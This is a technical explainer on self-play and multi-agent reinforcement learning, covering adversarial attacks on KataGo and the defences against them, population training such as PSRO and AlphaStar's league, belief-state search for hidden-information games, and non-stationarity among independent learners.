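On high-end consumer hardware, KataGo takes over an hour to choose a move when it searches 10 million positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 positions a move. If the adversary played black and white equally often, its 97.3% win rate means it averaged about 0.95 a game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. An equilibrium player would have held it to 0, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting would then be at least 0.95 out of a possible 1.

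Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Other programs that learn by self-play share the weakness. The adversary won a few per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them, and human players have used the ring attack against several more. Wang and colleagues also discuss separate work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 65% of games when the replica searched 800 positions a move.

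### Three defences

From December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network searched only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary trained further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

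Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program. The first was KataGo's own, with over twice as much training on ring positions as before. The second took nine rounds. In each round, the team trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.

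The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can directly relate distant parts of the board. All three defended programs lost to new adversaries:

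| Defence | Adversary | Positions the defended program searches per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (December 2023) | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
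| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The new type of attack in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which revives one of the adversary's dead groups. This adversary needed only 6% as much computation as KataGo. The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4% in the table shows. Extra search also helps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network drops from 65% to 27% when that network searches 65,536 positions a move.

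In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo could typically beat all the earlier adversaries with a modest amount of search, so the training did not cycle. But the next adversary would find another variation of the ring attack. The variations look much alike to humans, and all are about equally easy to defend against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

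*ResTNet* (2024), another network design, alternates transformer and convolutional layers and significantly reduces the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. However, this result is for an existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that resisting a known attack is much easier than resisting a new one designed to beat the defended program.

### Why the guarantee survives

These results are consistent with the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, which applies only if self-play reaches an equilibrium. KataGo's losses show that its training did not reach one. They also show that a program can beat every known opponent without being close to equilibrium.

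A likely reason is that self-play seldom reaches the positions in which KataGo goes wrong. To learn that a ring can be vulnerable, KataGo would have to play against a copy that attacks rings competently, but the copy has the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because the transformer shared the weakness, which rules out the convolutional network as its cause. They suggest that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Starting 0.08% of games from ring positions succeeded, at least against the existing adversary, which also suggests that self-play had included too few of these positions.

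If this is right, changing where games begin should help more generally. AlphaZero always starts from the empty board, but Go-Exploit starts some games from stored positions that came up in earlier games or during search. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that Go-Exploit plays more strongly than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, though it could do better by favouring the positions from which the network has most to learn. These gains in playing strength do not show how Go-Exploit would fare against an adversary.

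The rarity of these positions in training probably explains only part of the weakness. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo trained on large numbers of ring attacks and still failed to recognise slightly different ones. The network seems to have learned particular ring shapes rather than the general principle, which amateurs pick up easily. If so, fixing the weakness would require both better coverage of positions and better generalisation from them.

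### Training against a population

Population training tackles the lack of variety directly, by having the learner play a range of policies instead of only its current copy. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general version called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a set of policies, which at first contains a single policy that moves at random.
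2. Play the policies against each other many times and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each action is the choice of a policy, and compute a mixture for each player, such as an equilibrium of the small game.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures. The opponents stay frozen, so any single-agent learning method can do this.
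5. Add the new policies to the sets and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players' policy sets initially contain only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added to both sets. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the sets contain all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No policy earns more than 0 on average against it, so the process can stop. Training against the latest copy finds the same three policies in the same order but discards each one as it finds the next.

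Other methods differ only in the mixture they use in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy gives the endless cycle of best responses, and giving equal weight to all past policies gives fictitious play. With two players, using the equilibrium of the small game gives the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if its best responses are exact. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every policy in the game first, but many games need far fewer.

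The method takes a lot of computation. Each pass through step 4 is a complete training run, in which the new policy may have to relearn the basics. The payoff table has $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. With ten policies per player, that makes 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues also built a version that needs less computation. It trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and does without the full table, but each policy learns from slightly outdated copies of the others.

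They tested both versions on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Early in training, both approached equilibrium faster than neural fictitious self-play. They then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable, but both versions won more against fixed, weaker opponents. A learner with a limited training budget may therefore have to choose between being hard to exploit and being good at exploiting others.

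### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, uses population training on a much larger scale. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each controlling one of three "races" with different units. Strategies often beat one another in cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games, and then placed them in a league. The league regularly stores frozen copies of its members as extra opponents, and it has three types of learner:

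- Main agents are the ones meant for actual use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players in the league, and 15% against past versions that they can no longer beat and strong past exploiters.
- Main exploiters train to beat the main agents. Once they succeed, or run out of time, the league stores a copy and resets them to the human-imitating network, so that they look for a new weakness.
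- League exploiters train against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

When main agents play past versions of themselves, they mostly face the ones that beat them most often. If an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three past versions, choosing them in proportion to its losses gives them 7%, 36% and 57% of the games. Fictitious play would divide the games equally and waste many on opponents the agent almost always beats.

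The team tested these choices in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The comparison below used only main agents, without exploiters. Elo measures playing strength, and the last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
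| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing only against the latest copy quickly produced a strong agent, but it lost the ability to beat some of its predecessors. Adding past opponents fixed this without making the agent weaker. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. With the same additions, a measure that compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

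In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The run lasted 44 days and created almost 900 AI players. It used 12 learners, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, for a total of about 17,000 chip-days.

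Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ranked games did not directly test how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. Players did not know they were facing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Even so, some Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base.

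## Hidden information and the limits of AlphaGo's search

In many games, players cannot see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards in poker or parts of the map in StarCraft II. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games still holds, but AlphaGo's search does not carry over, because it gives each position a single value. When players see different things, a position's value depends on what each player believes about the hidden facts, and those beliefs depend on the policies that led to the position. Self-play can still produce very strong programs for such games, but they must use a different kind of search or none.

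### Why a fixed value for each position fails

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The table gives the first player's winnings:

| | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
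|---|---|---|---|
| First plays rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| First plays paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| First plays scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, rock earns $-0.4 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0$ on average, and paper and scissors also earn 0.

If the first player chooses in secret and the second player then chooses without seeing that move, the game is the same but now has a sequence of positions to search. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and has a perfect value network, which gives the value of each position under equilibrium play. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 if the second player answers with the equilibrium mix. The search therefore gives no reason to prefer the equilibrium mix to always playing scissors, which loses 2 a round to an opponent who notices.

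Searching one move deeper does not help if the search treats the first move as visible, as it is in Go. The second player would then answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so rock would be worth −1, and paper and scissors −2 each. The search would choose rock every time and lose 1 per round to an opponent who plays paper.

Both searches go wrong because the value of rock depends on how often the first player chooses it. Rock is worth 0 if the first player chooses it 40% of the time, but −1 if the first player always chooses it and the opponent has learned to expect it. In Go, the value of a move does not depend on how likely the player was to make it.

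Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this the backward dependence problem. It also arises when players cooperate. Suppose two players win if they choose the same side of a coin, and the second cannot see the first one's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability $p$, the second player's position is worth $\max(p, 1-p)$. Backward induction, which solved the pile-of-stones game, cannot start here because it would have to calculate that value before $p$ is known.

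### Searching over shared beliefs

The solution is to include the players' beliefs in the description of a position. Brown and colleagues explain this with a card game in which each of two players privately receives one of 52 cards and, on each turn, folds, calls or raises. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising for every possible card. The referee draws an action at random using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card, and plays it. Both players then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card.

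The two versions are strategically identical if the players know each other's policies, a standard assumption in game theory. But in the second version neither player has private information, as in Go. Its positions are called public belief states, and each consists of everything that has happened in public and the probability that each player holds each card. In this game, a position includes 104 probabilities and a single move consists of 156.

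Garrido-Merchán gives a smaller example from Kuhn poker, where the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or a queen, and checks two thirds of the time with a king. After a check, the three cards have relative weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, so the probabilities that the player holds each one are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If the player always checked with a king too, the probabilities would still be one third each. The public event is the same in both cases, but the belief state differs and may have a different value.

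In the rock-paper-scissors game, the belief state after the first move is the first player's mix, with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for rock, paper and scissors. Its value is what the first player earns against the best reply:

$$V(r,p,s) = \min(p - 2s,\; 2s - r,\; 2r - 2p)$$

Always playing rock gives −1, and choosing each action a third of the time gives −1/3. The value reaches 0 only when $r = p = 2s$, which is the equilibrium mix. A search that compares belief states can therefore find this mix, while a search with fixed values misses it.

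ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research, learns by self-play and searches over belief states. It works as follows:

1. Start from the current belief state and build a tree of possible continuations a few moves deep.
2. Choose a policy for both players throughout the tree, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the beliefs at each endpoint. A value network then estimates what each possible private hand is worth given those beliefs.
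3. Improve the policy with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies a rule such as regret matching separately at each decision. The new policy changes the beliefs at the endpoints, so evaluate them again. Repeat this step many times.
4. Average the values calculated for the starting belief state, and use the result as a training example for the value network.
5. Choose one of the endpoints, make it the new starting point, and repeat until the game ends.

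AlphaZero can evaluate a position once and keep the result, whereas ReBeL has to re-evaluate the endpoints of its search whenever the policy changes. In a game like Go, which has no hidden information, ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero with a different search algorithm. Brown and colleagues proved that, with an idealised value network, ReBeL approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

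During training, ReBeL knows both players' policies because it controls both. It doesn't know a real opponent's policy, and relying on a guess can be dangerous. Suppose ReBeL moves second in the rock-paper-scissors game and calculates that its opponent plays rock with probability 0.4001, paper with probability 0.3999 and scissors with probability 0.2. Always playing paper is a best reply to that mix and earns 0.0001 a round on average. But an opponent who knows how ReBeL works could play scissors every time and win 2 a round.

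ReBeL avoids this by picking a random iteration of its CFR calculation and acting as if both players were using the policies from that iteration. It might still play paper with certainty in a given game, but the opponent cannot predict which iteration it will pick, and its choices average out to nearly the equilibrium mix. Sokota and colleagues' 2023 paper instead adds a small reward for randomising, so that each part of the game has exactly one equilibrium, and proves that a solution of the belief-state game then also solves the original game with the same added reward. The smaller the reward, the closer this solution is to a Nash equilibrium.

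In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds a hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Training used one machine to update the networks and up to 128 machines, with eight GPUs each, to generate games. Self-play was essential. In a simplified version of hold'em, a value network trained on randomly generated beliefs about the players' cards learned nothing useful, presumably because few of those beliefs resembled ones that arise in real play.

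### One method for Go and poker

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021) uses a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden. It also searches over belief states with CFR, but its tree grows during the search, as AlphaZero's does. The search alternates between updating the policy on the current tree and adding new positions where play seems likely to go. One network, trained through self-play, supplies both values and suggested moves. If the network's values are accurate enough, the exploitability of the result is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ or faster, where $T$ is the number of search iterations.

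In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by 0.007 big blinds a hand over 3.1 million hands. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of games against PimBot, the best previous program, with 400 simulations per search, compared with PimBot's 10 million. PimBot uses determinization, a common shortcut that guesses the hidden facts, searches as if they were visible, and repeats this for many guesses. It can work well in practice, but more computation does not necessarily bring it closer to optimal play.

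The general method is weaker in games where nothing is hidden. In Go, Student of Games played at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional, but it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, even with twice as many simulations per search (16,000 to 8,000). Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's tree search is more efficient than CFR when both players can see everything.

### Too many possibilities to list

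Belief-state search also has trouble when there is too much hidden information. Two-player Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands per player, so a network can take a probability for each as input. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. Noam Brown, ReBeL's first author, says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that the methods used for poker break down at this scale.

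Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, causes a similar problem. A player has to consider which positions the opponent might think possible, which positions the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that this chain can include $10^{18}$ positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player Texas hold'em.

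The program Obscuro considers only the start of this chain. It samples a few hundred of the positions that fit its own observations, keeps those that the opponent might plausibly be considering, and discards those further along the chain. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game. Some of the discarded positions could matter, so the method has no general guarantee. Even so, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4 on consumer hardware. It used no self-play training and evaluated positions with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program.

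### Stratego without search

DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained one network by self-play to arrange the pieces and choose the moves, using regularized Nash dynamics to prevent cycling. The network's input includes the last 40 moves and the types that each opposing piece could still be, but DeepNash never estimates how likely each type is given the opponent's policy.

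DeepNash still learned to use hidden information. In one game, it chased an opponent's strong piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for DeepNash's strongest piece, attacked it with the Spy, the only piece that can capture the strongest one by attacking it, and lost the Spy. In another game, which DeepNash won, it had lost two valuable pieces but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it knew the identity of many of the opponent's best pieces while its own remained hidden.

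DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in its rankings. However, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results overstate DeepNash's strength, because most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed policy. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

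A more recent result suggests that self-play may need less special treatment than this. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They used a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, rewarded only wins and losses, and trained for seven days on four GPUs. The program beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It played better with a running average of the network's parameters than with the latest ones.

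### Search returns to Stratego

Sokota and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces Ataraxos, which combines self-play with a search that never lists all the possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. After self-play training, a separate network learns to predict these pieces from Ataraxos's games against itself. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements. It tries its candidate moves on them, playing out up to 40 moves with its own policy on both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It then adjusts its policy slightly towards the moves that did best and picks its move at random from the adjusted policy's probabilities.

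The search has to keep its changes to the trained policy small. In tests, Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When the team removed the penalty for moving away from the trained policy, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share. With the penalty but a much cruder guess about the hidden pieces, the rating was 2,148.

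Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This tested exploitability better than AlphaStar's anonymous games did, although nobody in these matches trained a program specifically to beat Ataraxos, as Wang and colleagues did to beat KataGo.

The training cost was also far lower than DeepNash's:

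| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play | None | 1,000 simulated continuations per move |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World Championship demonstration games | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

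The DeepNash cost is Sokota and colleagues' estimate, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long training took.

When Ataraxos plays a human, it estimates the hidden pieces as if a copy of itself had arranged them. These estimates may be poor if the human has unusual habits, and Ataraxos does not learn those habits during a match. This is reasonable in a two-player zero-sum game, since a policy close to equilibrium is safe against any opponent.

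## Non-stationarity: learning while others learn

In AlphaGo, ReBeL and the other self-play programs described so far, one training process controls both sides of the game. In traffic, trading or a team of robots, each agent often learns from its own results while the others are learning too. Whenever one agent changes its policy, the environment changes for the rest. This effect, called non-stationarity, undermines methods that work well for a single agent, and even when learning converges, the result may be poor.

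### The environment one agent faces

The formula for playing against a copy, from the first section, extends to any number of agents with different policies. Let $\pi^{-i}$ stand for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $a^{-i}$ for their actions. Agent $i$ then faces these transition probabilities and average rewards:

$$p_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(a^j \mid s)\Big]\, p(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

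$$r_i(s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(a^j \mid s)\Big]\, R_i(s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

The product in brackets is the probability that the others choose the actions $a^{-i}$, so both formulas average over everything the others might do.

If the others never change their policies, $p_i$ and $r_i$ are fixed, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán shows that its optimal policy is exactly a best response to the others. This also holds when the others have memory, as long as the state includes that memory. Suppose the opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma plays tit-for-tat, which means copying the learner's previous move. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The learner only needs to track the opponent's next move, so the problem has two states. If each round counts 0.6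 times as much as the one before, the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. When the opponent is about to cooperate, this policy is worth about 7.8, while always cooperating is worth 7.5.

Now suppose the others are learning. After update $k$ their policies are $\pi^{-i}_k$, and putting these into the formulas gives $p_{i,k}$ and $r_{i,k}$. Agent $i$'s environment is non-stationary if these quantities change with $k$ although the underlying rules $p$ and $R_i$ stay the same. For example, suppose a warehouse robot has to go through a door that another robot blocks 10% of the time. Going through works with probability 0.9. If the other robot learns a new route and blocks the door 60% of the time, the same action works with probability 0.4, even though the warehouse itself has not changed. An agent's average return can therefore change while its own policy stays the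 same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes non-stationarity caused by other learners from non-stationarity in single-agent problems, which comes from the environment itself. A robot's motor may wear out, but not in response to what the robot learns. Other learners do respond, and Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can adapt to each other in an endless cycle.

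### The climbing game

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. A common choice of algorithm is Q-learning. In a game with a single state, it keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action is worth and, after action $a$ earns reward $r$, makes the update

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

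where $\alpha$ is the step size. The estimate moves a little towards each new reward, so it follows the action's recent average.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested independent Q-learners on small common-payoff games. In the easiest, two agents choose between two actions and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The agents quickly learned to coordinate, on one action in about half of the trials and on the other in the rest. So it is possible to learn successfully while a partner learns. The climbing game is harder. Both players receive the amount in the table:

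| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play A, which gives 11. A single controller choosing for both players would find it after trying all nine combinations. Independent learners start by trying actions at random, and reduce the amount of random exploration as they gain experience. Row's average reward for each action depends on what the partner is doing at the time:

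| Partner's policy | A is worth | B is worth | C is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action 1/3 of the time | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| C 90%, A and B 5% each | −0.95 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| C 96%, A and B 2% each | −0.38 | 5.30 | 4.80 |
| B 96%, A and C 2% each | −28.58 | 6.24 | 0.10 |

At first, A looks worst to Row because it averages $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$. C looks best to both Row and the partner, so both settle on C and earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, since Row could earn 6 by playing B while the partner plays C. But B is better than C for Row only once the partner explores less than 8% of the time. Above that rate, the occasional −30 outweighs the gain. After Row moves to B, the partner can earn 7 by also playing B, and switches once Row's exploration drops below about 5%.

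They stay there because each would have to move to A before it was worthwhile, and a player who moves alone gets −30. A is Row's best action only if the partner already plays A at least 31% of the time, and the threshold rises to 73% if the partner plays B the rest of the time. The partner faces similar thresholds. Claus and Boutilier's simulation followed the same path, from a payoff of 5 to 6 to 7, over 2,500 rounds.

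They also argue that such learners will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action, reduce their step sizes at a suitable rate and gradually stop exploring. But the climbing game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, worth 11 and 7, and the result does not guarantee the better one. Reaching an equilibrium can also be slow, because each further step towards it takes longer as exploration declines.

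Seeing each other's actions does not make the learners more certain to find the best equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners, which observe the partner's actions and learn a separate value for each of the nine combinations. They eventually learn that A with A is worth 11. But they choose their own actions by weighting these values according to how often the partner has played each action. This gives roughly the same averages as in the table above, so they behave much like independent learners. The problem, known as relative overgeneralisation, is that an action that is excellent with the right partner can have a very low average value.

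### What breaks in single-agent methods

The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, its step size to shrink at a suitable rate, and the transition probabilities and rewards to stay fixed. When other agents are also learning, the values that Q-learning is trying to estimate change during training, and the proof no longer applies. The estimates may still settle if the other agents' policies settle, but the algorithm does not guarantee that they will.

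Stored experience also becomes misleading. Many deep reinforcement learning methods save past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, which is efficient when the environment does not change. Suppose half of Row's buffer comes from the early period, when the partner acted at random, and half from the later period, when the partner played C 96% of the time. Row would estimate the value of B as $(-5.67 + 5.30)/2 = -0.18$ and that of C as $(1.67 + 4.80)/2 = 3.23$. B is the better action against the current partner, but the old data makes C look better.

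Finally, a value estimate depends on the partner's policy as well as the agent's own. Always playing C earns 1.67 against a random partner, 4.80 against one who mostly plays C and 0.10 against one who mostly plays B. If the partner changes, Row's return can fall from 4.80 to 0.10 even though Row still always plays C, so one agent's training log is not enough to tell whether that agent is improving.

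### What no uncoupled rule can do

Even with a better algorithm than Q-learning, there is a limit to what independent learners can achieve, as Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's policy updates may depend on everyone's current policies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is the usual situation for independent learners. A trading firm, for example, can see what its rivals do much more easily than what they stand to gain. They showed that no smooth uncoupled rule that responds to current policies but not past ones converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with exactly one equilibrium.

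One of their examples shows why. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds earns 1. In the only equilibrium, all three play heads half the time. If player 3 instead earns 1.083 for playing heads against player 1's tails, player 1 plays heads 52% of the time in the new equilibrium, which leaves player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. Players 2 and 3 still play heads half the time.

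Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so when player 1 is at 52% and the others are at 50%, player 1's rule must leave its policy unchanged because this might be the equilibrium. The rule must do the same in the original game, where 52% is not the equilibrium. The same argument applies to each player, so no player's rule corrects that player's own small drift from the equilibrium.

Convergence needs such a pull. If the equilibrium is stable in the sense the theorem requires, a small region of starting points around it must shrink in volume as the players learn. Close to the equilibrium, the rate at which that volume changes is the sum of the three players' own pulls, which is zero. So the equilibrium is not stable in that sense.

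The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- Uncoupled rules can converge in special classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that membership of such a class can itself supply the missing information. A player in a zero-sum game, for example, can work out the opponent's payoffs by reversing the sign of its own.
- Uncoupled rules can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights work in this way.
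- Some rules stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although they keep leaving it.
- Rules with memory and randomness can do more, which Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, examine. According to Garrido-Merchán, remembering two rounds and choosing partly at random is enough for play to converge in games that have an equilibrium without randomising. No rule with a limited memory makes the players' probabilities converge in every game.

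The theorem also doesn't apply when a designer trains all the agents together and knows everyone's payoffs. Nor does it explain the failure in the climbing game, where the learners converge, but to the worse of two equilibria. A remedy for non-stationarity may therefore address one of these problems but not the other.

### Training together, acting separately

One approach is to give the agents extra information only during training. Training often takes place in a simulator, where designers can see everything, while a deployed robot has only its own sensors. In centralised training with decentralised execution, each agent has an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which estimates values and sees all the agents' observations and actions. After training, the agent needs only its actor. Two well-known examples are MADDPG, which gives each agent its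 own critic, and COMA, in which the agents share one.

COMA also tries to measure how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. It compares the value of what happened with the average value over the actions the agent might have taken instead, while keeping the others' actions fixed:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid o^i)\, Q\big(s, (a^{-i}, b)\big)$$

Here $o^i$ is what agent $i$ observes. In the climbing game, suppose the partner plays C, and Row plays C 96% of the time and A and B 2% each. Row tries B and earns 6. The average payoff over Row's actions is $0.02 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 6 + 0.96 \times 5 = 4.92$, so B gets credit for $6 - 4.92 = 1.08$ and Row becomes more likely to play it.

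Sources disagree about whether a centralised critic solves non-stationarity. Papoudakis and colleagues write that under MADDPG each agent perceives the environment as stationary, while Garrido-Merchán objects that the critic still depends on a joint policy that keeps changing. Both are partly right. Given the current state and everyone's actions, the probability of each next state depends only on the environment's rules, so it does not change during training. But the value of a next state depends on how everyone acts afterwards, and their policies are still changing.

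The climbing game ends after one move, so its critic has only nine fixed values to learn and the second difficulty does not arise. The learners would still end up at the payoff of 7, because Row's actor has to choose without seeing the partner's action. Its updates therefore average the critic's values over the partner's current policy, which gives the same numbers as before. A critic makes learning more stable, but it does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

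Full centralisation, where one controller chooses every agent's action, would solve the climbing game, but it is often impractical. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the controller has to communicate with all of them during use.

### Value factorisation

Value factorisation also trains the agents together, but splits the team's joint value into one part per agent. The split is meant to satisfy Individual-Global-Max, which means that if each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, the joint action is also the best for the team. The agents then don't need to communicate when they act. Value decomposition networks (VDN) do this by adding the parts, $Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i$. QMIX, a more flexible method, combines them with a network in which raising one agent's part can never lower the total.

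Some games do not satisfy these restrictions. In the climbing game, the closest fit using a sum of one term per agent (by squared error, with all nine outcomes weighted equally) gives A with A a value of −9.2, B with B −9.9 and C with C 8.8. The true values are 11, 7 and 5. Each agent would choose C, and the team would earn 5.

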